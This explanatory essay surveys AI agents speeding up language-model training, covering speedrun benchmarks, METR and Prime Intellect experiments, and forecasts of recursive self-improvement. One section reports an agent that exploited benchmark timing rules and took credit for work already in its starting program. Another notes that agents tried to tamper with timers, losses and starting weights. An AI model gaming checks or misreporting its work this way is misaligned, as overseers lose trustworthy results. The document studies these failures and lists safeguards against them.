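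Without hints describing the answer, no combination recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. With pseudocode, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40%, and with all three hints it recovered 46% using its best search method. Many of the agents' programs crashed. Adding FlexAttention's documentation to the prompt slightly worsened results on the record that used it.

The agents did even worse when they had to build on their own earlier work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second, and none of the third. A search that has to combine dozens of improvements won't work if errors accumulate this quickly.

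Those models are now old, and researchers have mostly tested newer ones on other tasks. Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and an agent called Autoresearch, on a later stretch of the speedrun without hints. They recovered 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their compute on hyperparameter tuning. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, no internet access, and five months of human progress to match. The lower percentage doesn't mean newer agents are worse, because the later records are harder to improve on and the agents had to match many of them in one go.

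### Ten thousand runs on the optimiser track

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much longer search. For two weeks in spring 2026, the company let two agents work on a separate track of the speedrun. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7.

This track fixes the model architecture and the data. Entrants can change only the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and related settings. The score is the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, regardless of how long each step takes, so a record does not necessarily reduce training time.

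The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. That is an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, or about ten minutes on eight chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, all the runs would have cost $42,000, but Prime Intellect used chips that were otherwise idle.

| Round | What the agents had to work with | Claude Code's best | Codex's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The benchmark and public sources | 3,100 steps | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
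| Novelty | The same, but every idea had to be new | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second | Results and ideas from both earlier rounds | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | Those results and newer human methods | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The human record stood at 2,990 steps, so Claude Code's final recipe needed 2% fewer.

The novelty round is the most informative part of the experiment. The agents had to check each idea against the public leaderboard, published papers and their own earlier work before testing it. They had many ideas, but neither agent beat the baseline with any of them.

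The successful rounds relied heavily on human work. People overtook the agents' best results between the second and third rounds, and both agents built their final recipes on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had posted. Claude Code came across Contra-Muon in the first round only because someone restarted the agent after it had stopped working, and it then looked at the latest public submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run. Codex also took about 74 hours to get from a Muon variant that rescales rows after orthogonalisation to a similar one that rescales them before.

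Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, which the company later had a monitoring agent do. Staff also stepped in when an agent broke the rules, kept returning to one method or needed a restart, and early on they had to explain that the aim was to keep improving on each new record. Claude Code often stopped to ask for instructions despite written rules to continue, which left it idle for about 22 hours of the first round. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

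Both agents also made mistakes that appear in papers by human researchers. Codex ended some runs before the learning rate had fully decayed, the same error Kaddour and colleagues found in four published methods. The agents sometimes tested a new optimiser without first tuning its learning rate, and rejected it when it did badly. Prime Intellect suspects this is why they dropped Shampoo and SOAP in the first round. SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes.

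The agents were also better at adding components than at removing them. Only about 5% of the runs tested whether a recipe would do as well with a component removed. When Claude Code did this thoroughly at the end of the third round and retuned some settings, it cut about 20 more steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

### Newer models without internet access

For its August experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access, partly because they had relied so much on other people's submissions. It tested 18 models on the same track in a total of 153 runs, each using eight H200s and lasting up to about eight days. The baseline took 3,290 steps. The best human claim by then was 2,600 steps, but it was still awaiting acceptance.

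| Model | Best result | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 appeared in both experiments, and its results give some idea of how much the human submissions helped. It reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could access them online, but only 3,234 in August, when it could not. The August run was also much shorter, so the lack of internet access doesn't explain the whole difference.

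Claude Fable 5 got well below the record from May without looking anything up. But a model can also use methods from its training data, and newer models were trained on more recent papers. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and says the winning ingredients all resemble published ones. The company isn't sure whether this is due to the contest or a limit of the models.

Most models proposed similar ideas, so the gap in their results came mainly from how they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky seed, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline results with three seeds before running eight. They also retested failed ideas after changing the recipe and removed parts that had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new form of normalisation made them useless.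 Claude Fable 5 tried changes in pairs when single changes no longer worked, and found some that helped only together.

The models also ran small simulations to avoid wasting training runs, with mixed success. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton-Schulz step and found some that brought nearly all singular values within 0.1% of 1 in exact arithmetic. In training, these coefficients gave a slightly higher loss than the usual ones (3.2890 compared with 3.2868). This agrees with Khona and colleagues' finding that exact orthogonalisation matters little.

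The ranking is approximate because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so each figure shows what a model can do on a good attempt.

### Agents on the main speedrun track

Saving time on the main track is harder, since an agent can't ignore the cost of each step. METR examined the first four records there that officially credit an AI agent, all from late 2025 and early 2026:

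- Hiverge improved how the chips share work and how the model controls its skip connections.
- Locus fused the calculation of the loss into a single kernel.
- Aster improved the way a kernel accesses memory.
- Station raised the lowest learning rate in the schedule and trained on shorter texts at first. It also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of the settings for attention, a bug that people had missed for months.

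METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It notes that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might look similar. Each AI record also has a human co-author, and nobody has published how much the co-author contributed, how many attempts failed or how much compute the search took.

METR itself ran six agents, starting them from record 78 (85.56 seconds). Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for its experiments. METR then repeated the promising results at least 40 times. Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the recipe by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve it, but their gains disappeared in the repeats.

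METR estimates that contributors to the speedrun need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human labour would yield roughly 4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because 70 to 90% of their spending went on experiments, while METR left compute out of the human cost. The two contributors it interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records. METR also thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to run too many experiments, but doubts that a more efficient one would have increased the total speedup.

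METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas but described most of them as minor adjustments to settings, unlikely to help other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader, an improvement of about 0.4%, which the agent found by measuring how long each part of a step took. Opus 4.8's best change gave more of the schedule to the final stage with long texts and saved about 60 steps.

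In June 2026 Recursive reported a larger gain on the same track, cutting the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or about 2.8%. Its system runs many lines of research in parallel, combines the promising ones, and checks whether each result comes from noise or from exploiting the rules before building on it.

### Autoresearch on nanochat

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is close to the simplest version of the loop. An agent edits the training code for a small nanochat model, trains it for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the loss falls. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text rather than per token, so the agent can't improve its score just by changing how the text is split into tokens.

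Training every trial for the same length of time automatically penalises changes that slow the steps down, but it also ties the result to one chip and one short run. Karpathy therefore tested the improvements on a larger model. After an agent had worked for about two days, he added about 20 of its changes to the full recipe and reported that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12×. The agent found these changes in a recipe that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

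Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents then worked on the task in a public project called autoresearch@home. Recursive compared its own system with the project's best solution, after removing some minor exploits from that solution and averaging its result over ten seeds.

| Solution | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer with AdamW | 1.059 |
| Best of autoresearch@home | 0.9372 |
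| Recursive, starting from the plain transformer | 0.9344 |
| Recursive, starting from Karpathy's code | 0.9109 |

The best community solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's best solution to reach the loss from Karpathy's first overnight search. Recursive's search did better when it started from the stronger code than from the plain transformer, although it improved the plain transformer by a large amount. Recursive acknowledges that its models may have already learned the public techniques before the search, so the result from the plain transformer isn't evidence that the system invented a modern recipe from scratch.

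### Anthropic's 52× and the starting code

Anthropic has measured much larger speedups in a test it repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

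The 52× speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Suppose the original took 104 seconds and Claude's version takes 2. A team whose own code already ran in 2.2 seconds would gain only 1.1× by switching. A search can achieve a 52× speedup only if the original code takes at least 52 times longer than the task requires.

Anthropic makes this point too, and warns against reading the number as a real-world training speedup. It considers the comparison between models more informative, because the models all started from the same code. By that measure, they improved strikingly in eleven months. The comparison with humans is harder to interpret because it covers less than a day's work. METR cites earlier benchmarks in which agents beat people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones, and a researcher with several weeks might get far beyond 4×.

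METR's 1.5% and Anthropic's 52× are therefore compatible. They come from different models and tasks, but how optimised the starting code was probably explains most of the difference. The speedrun had already been through 77 records. Someone could reasonably expect an agent to speed up an unoptimised training program severalfold in a day, but a current speedrun recipe by only a per cent or two.

### A record that exploited the clock

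An agent that searches for ways to reduce the measured training time will also find some that don't improve the training. In a 2026 experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, one program contained both real improvements and changes that only lowered the measured time. The task was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts of 100 million tokens, without internet access.

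The fastest known program took 1.98 seconds, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve it. Fable did, mainly by training first on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on 28 × 28 images, and finally on full-size ones. The early steps require much less arithmetic, which saves more time than the slightly longer schedule adds. The technique is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the published CIFAR records. The other two models had considered it but never tried it.

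Fable's program also took advantage of the timing rules by preparing all the randomly altered training images before the clock started. The original program did this work during the timed run. In its searches, Fable also repeatedly submitted near-identical copies of a program to try to get a faster machine. One program waited 60 untimed seconds before training to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

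| Program and timing | Seconds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 | – |
| Fable's program, timed fairly | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| With image preparation off the clock | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| On selected fast machines as well | 1.726 | 12.7% |

About 40% of the apparent saving was therefore not a training speedup at all.

In its best attempt, Fable declared the work finished with half its budget left. It began the cool-down trick after receiving an automatic message to keep improving. In its notes, Fable called the real improvements "genuine", so it apparently distinguished them from the tricks. But its reports weren't reliable enough to replace an audit. In one attempt with almost no real speedup, it took credit for parts of the starting program.

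### Checks on an automated search

A long search finds lucky results as well as exploits. In the August experiment, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if eight runs had an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe with a true loss of 3.28 would pass this test by chance about once in a thousand tries, which implies that the loss of a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If all of them had a true loss of 3.28 and each were run once, the lowest measured loss would be about 0.004 below that by chance. In djdumpling's speedrun experiments, a difference of that size was worth 30 steps, or 2% of the schedule, which is more than the true gain of either of METR's best agents. Even with eight runs per variant, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one variant cleared Prime Intellect's margin by luck. The finalists therefore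 need new runs that were not used to select them.

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Lucky seeds | Repeat the finalists many times with new seeds |
| Work moved off the clock | Count the preparation for each run in its time |
| Faster or cooler machines | Fix the type of machine, average over many, and time the baseline on the same ones |
| Changes to the timer or the reported loss | Keep both in files that the agent can't edit, and calculate the loss from the model's raw outputs |
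| Weights trained in advance | Test that the model is untrained when the clock starts |
| Solutions remembered from training data | Start from a record newer than the data, and ask the model what it knows of later ones |
| Tricks that fit only the exact target | Have an expert read the code, and test it at another target or model size |

METR added its protections for the timer, the loss and the starting weights after agents tried to cheat with each of them. It also found that models starting from record 12 showed knowledge of later records. Claude Opus 4.7 named a known speedup it was about to apply. None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78.

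The last row needs human judgement. GPT-5.5 reduced the compute needed for the final steps by freezing some of the weights once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This worked in repeated runs and broke no explicit rule, but the maintainer would have rejected it as too closely fitted to the contest, even though he thought it was reasonable to freeze weights late in training.

Checking a result takes little time at this scale. Forty repeats of an 85-second run take less than an hour on the speedrun's eight chips. For a model that trains for weeks, even a second run may be too expensive.

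## Whether automated search could yield another tenfold cut

On heavily tuned training code, agents have mostly found speedups of between 1 and 12%. A tenfold cut would take about 20 successive gains of 12%, or 230 of 1%. The starting point here is a recipe a large developer might use today: a mixture-of-experts transformer with a well-tuned optimiser, filtered text, mostly 8-bit arithmetic and about 40% utilisation. If a run with this recipe takes 30 days, an improved recipe would have to reach the same target in three days on the same chips.

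An automated search could yield another tenfold cut in training time only if enough gains remain, agents can find them with experiments that fit the budget, the gains carry over from small test models to the large one, and they can be combined.

### How much is left to find

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives a low estimate of past progress. He thinks that changes to the learning algorithm have saved less than 10× since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the tuning of its settings. He roughly attributes up to 3× to mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5× to five smaller changes such as rotary encoding, and perhaps 2× to tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. The total works out to about 30% a year. If he is right, automated search would have to find as much again as the whole field found in eight years. Better use of the hardware can't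 make up the difference indefinitely, because there are limits to how far utilisation can rise and precision can fall.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, which Byrnes quotes. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2×, sometimes of 2× and occasionally of 10×. He guessed that they now combine to give about 4× a year.

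A rate of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. He suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60% to 40%. When its engineers bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5× algorithmic gain, although each chip does no more work than before. Some of Byrnes's readers replied that the rate may have risen to 4× only recently, but he doubts that Amodei meant this. Both men's numbers are hard to check, since Amodei sees his company's unpublished results and Byrnes is an outsider to the field.

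Part of the disagreement may be about data, which Byrnes leaves out of his 10×. In his rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, better data contributes the most (8×), followed by cheaper hardware (6×), learning algorithms (5×) and optimised code (2.5×). Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes data and post-training (the stages after pretraining) in its estimate. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that gap, so Epoch AI attributes much of it to better data and to algorithms whose advantage grows with scale.

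Some of the largest data savings are also unavailable to a frontier developer. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation can't shorten the training of a model that has no stronger model to learn from.

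People learn new skills from far fewer examples than language models do, which is another reason to expect large gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI systems will eventually become good enough at research to devise a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person, or less. Human learning shows that much better use of data is possible, but it doesn't show that a GPU could do it with less arithmetic, and only less arithmetic would shorten training. The best methods in the NanoGPT Slowrun cut the data needed 13-fold but processed 75 times as many tokens. A humanlike learning algorithm would also be a fundamentally new method, and agents haven't yet found one in any of the speedrun searches.

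To achieve another tenfold cut, a search that can change only the optimiser, settings and architecture would therefore have to do better than the field has done since 2018. A search that can also choose and write the training data has more room to reduce training time.

### The cost of the experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, five times as many as the example GPT-2 run. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which developers can test with a few passes through the network. A developer limited to either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s could still have produced about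 half of the 36, and agents already have that much compute.

But the experiments are getting more expensive. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations. On H100s at 50% utilisation, that is about 560,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at $3 an hour. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models. But they measure the compute researchers used, and careful researchers could probably have managed with less.

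A tenfold cut would justify a search that used a lot of compute, because it would save nearly 28 million GPU-hours on a run the size of Llama 3.1's. The saving from one run would be used up by 900 trials that each took a thousandth of the full run's compute, or by 90 that each took a hundredth. Nearly all of the trials therefore have to use much smaller models, unless the developer can apply the resulting speedup to many runs.

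Agents that propose ideas faster would soon run short of chips to test them on, because experiments already take most of the compute at some companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Putting more thought into each experiment might compensate, but the paper describes the one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute as inconclusive.

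Forethought accepts that past progress needed exponentially more compute for experiments, but notes that it didn't need more data for them, because researchers can reuse the same text in every trial. It also disputes the idea that progress must stop when models surpass the human experts who supply good examples. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI systems could produce training data that is better than human work. Forethought expects producing data this way to be slower and more expensive than collecting it from experts.

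Choosing data is also one of the easier parts of the search to automate. An agent can train the same small model on each of ten candidate text mixtures and score the results on a fixed set of tests. It doesn't have to rewrite the training code, so it has fewer ways to introduce a bug. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and suggest that AI systems could take over some of the work on post-training data. They see filtering pretraining text as more of a one-time gain. The main risk is again that text chosen by benchmark score will resemble the benchmark.

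Inventing new methods is much harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This early result covers only one technique, but it agrees with the results of the speedrun searches.

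Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging ones. In a well-tuned training recipe, people have already found most of the easy improvements. METR estimates that each 1% improvement in the speedrun now takes $2,500 in labour, more than ten times the cost in the contest's first months. If the cost stayed at that level, a further tenfold cut would take about 230 such improvements and cost about $575,000, or two years of one person's time, but nothing suggests that it would.

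### From small models to large ones

Since most trials have to be small, the search can accept a change that stops helping in a large model, or reject one that helps only in a large one. The first mistake wastes a large trial. The second is harder to discover because nobody tests the rejected change again.

Josephson thinks the second mistake could forfeit very large gains. He estimates that changes that work best at large scale, mainly the transformer and its derivatives, account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain in compute efficiency. Suppose a new architecture only breaks even with the current one at $10^{18}$ operations, about the size of a speedrun trial, but its advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. An agent testing it at that size would find no gain and discard it. If the trend held, the new architecture would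 need about 190 times less compute than the current one at $10^{24}$ operations.

Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson quotes, replies that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal an advantage that grows with scale. Agents could look for such an advantage by testing each promising idea at three or four sizes and comparing how fast the loss falls as size increases, as well as which loss is lower. This multiplies the compute each trial needs, and small errors in tuning can hide a difference in how fast the loss falls.

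Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their growing budgets led them to look for such algorithms. A search with a fixed budget might find other kinds of improvement that developers have had little reason to look for.

The direct evidence on whether small-scale gains transfer to larger models is mixed. About 20 changes that an agent found on a small nanochat model also sped up the larger one, and much of the speedrun recipe worked at 1.5 billion parameters. In a project that Anthropic described in June 2026, agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute on the safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale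 models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

### An illustrative budget

Even gains that hold at full size may not multiply. In the two direct tests of combined improvements, about 70% of the gain remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table applies that figure to two hypothetical budgets. The hopeful one assumes the search finds something substantial in every area, while the cautious one assumes a well-tuned recipe leaves less room for improvement.

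| Source of the gain (invented numbers) | Hopeful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Settings | 1.1× | 1.05× |
| Data | 2× | 1.3× |
| Architecture | 2× | 1.2× |
| Hardware use | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| All multiplied | 9.5× | 2.3× |
| If 70% of the logarithmic gain survives | 4.8× | 1.8× |

The last row comes from raising each product to the power 0.7:

$$9.5^{0.7} \approx 4.8$$

In the hopeful case, the 30-day run would take about 6 days, instead of the 3 days you would get by multiplying the speedups together. In the cautious case, it would take 16 to 17 days.

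The 70% may be too harsh for hardware, since the 1.8× from faster kernels should multiply almost fully with the rest. If only the other four gains overlap, the hopeful total rises to about 5.8×. Those four would then have to multiply to about 12×, rather than the 5.3× in the table, to reach 10× overall.

The hopeful estimates would be hard to reach from today's recipes. A 1.8× gain in hardware use means raising utilisation from 40% to 72%, slightly more than FlashAttention-4 achieves in a single operation. The starting recipe already includes mixture-of-experts layers and filtered text, either of which could supply a factor of 2 to a recipe without it, so the search would have to discover something new that gives as large a gain. Without the gain from architecture, the hopeful total falls from 4.8× to about 3×.

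### How long a tenfold cut would take

Historical rates of progress give a separate estimate. If efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, the wait for a tenfold gain is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln r}$$

Doubling the pace of research halves the wait. It squares the yearly factor, so 1.6× a year becomes about 2.6×.

| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10× | At double the pace |
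|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Better recipes alone, Patel and Han | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 1.6× | Better recipes and data together, Patel and Han (rounded) | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The lower rates come from experiments with equal compute, but these were small and used benchmarks that may favour the newer data. The higher rates come from a period when training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so they include gains that appeared only because the models got larger. They also include improvements that make a model more capable without shortening its pretraining. For a run of fixed size, it seems more plausible that a tenfold cut would take two to five years than one year.

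Forethought concedes that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. In that case, the rate of 3× a year would fall to about 1.7×, and the wait for another tenfold cut would double to just over four years. Doubling the pace of research would then only bring the wait back to about two years.

Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and agents make the other half four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole project is 1.6 times as fast. The waits of 10.7 and 4.9 years would shrink to about 6.7 and 3.1 years.

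### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress could be much faster than these rates if each improvement in AI sped up the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong that feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

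The calculation follows one extra point around the loop:

1. A model that is one point better raises effective research effort by some percentage, $x$.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so $x$% more research effort eventually gives about $x$% more efficiency.
3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points, judging by how the index rises with training compute.

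The loop sustains itself if each point gained leads to at least one more, which requires $x$ to be at least about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimated $x$ from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude had increased their output fourfold. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI tools was close to zero. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point raised output by about 9%, enough to produce a little under 0.6 of a new point. Feedback of that strength speeds up progress but can't keep it accelerating.

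The result depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but say the value of an extra point has been rising. Their assumption that efficiency triples each year matters just as much. With Epoch AI's figure of 10× a year and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If half of that faster progress depended on larger training runs, the threshold would return to about 15%. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the group wrote that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

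Gains from agents could also come in spurts. In one of the paper's models, training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient speeds up training by only 1.8×, and the other process then limits further gains.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work, but the median researcher there said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

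Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold, and its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported no sustained doubling.

By November, METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The previous pace was the average from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Is Anthropic on the cusp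 of RSI?* (Rodriguez) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times that pace. A key piece of evidence was a plot of test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, whose slope roughly doubled around October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this investigation, interprets the findings as showing that the company has already crossed it.

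Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Most importantly, it measures how quickly a company's models become more capable, not how quickly the time to reach a fixed target is falling. The gains in capability come from better data, post-training and larger runs as well as more efficient training.

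If progress in training efficiency did speed up by the same factor, a doubling would give the waits in the last column of the table. A 1.4× speedup would cut the wait of nearly 11 years to between seven and eight, and the wait of five years to three and a half.
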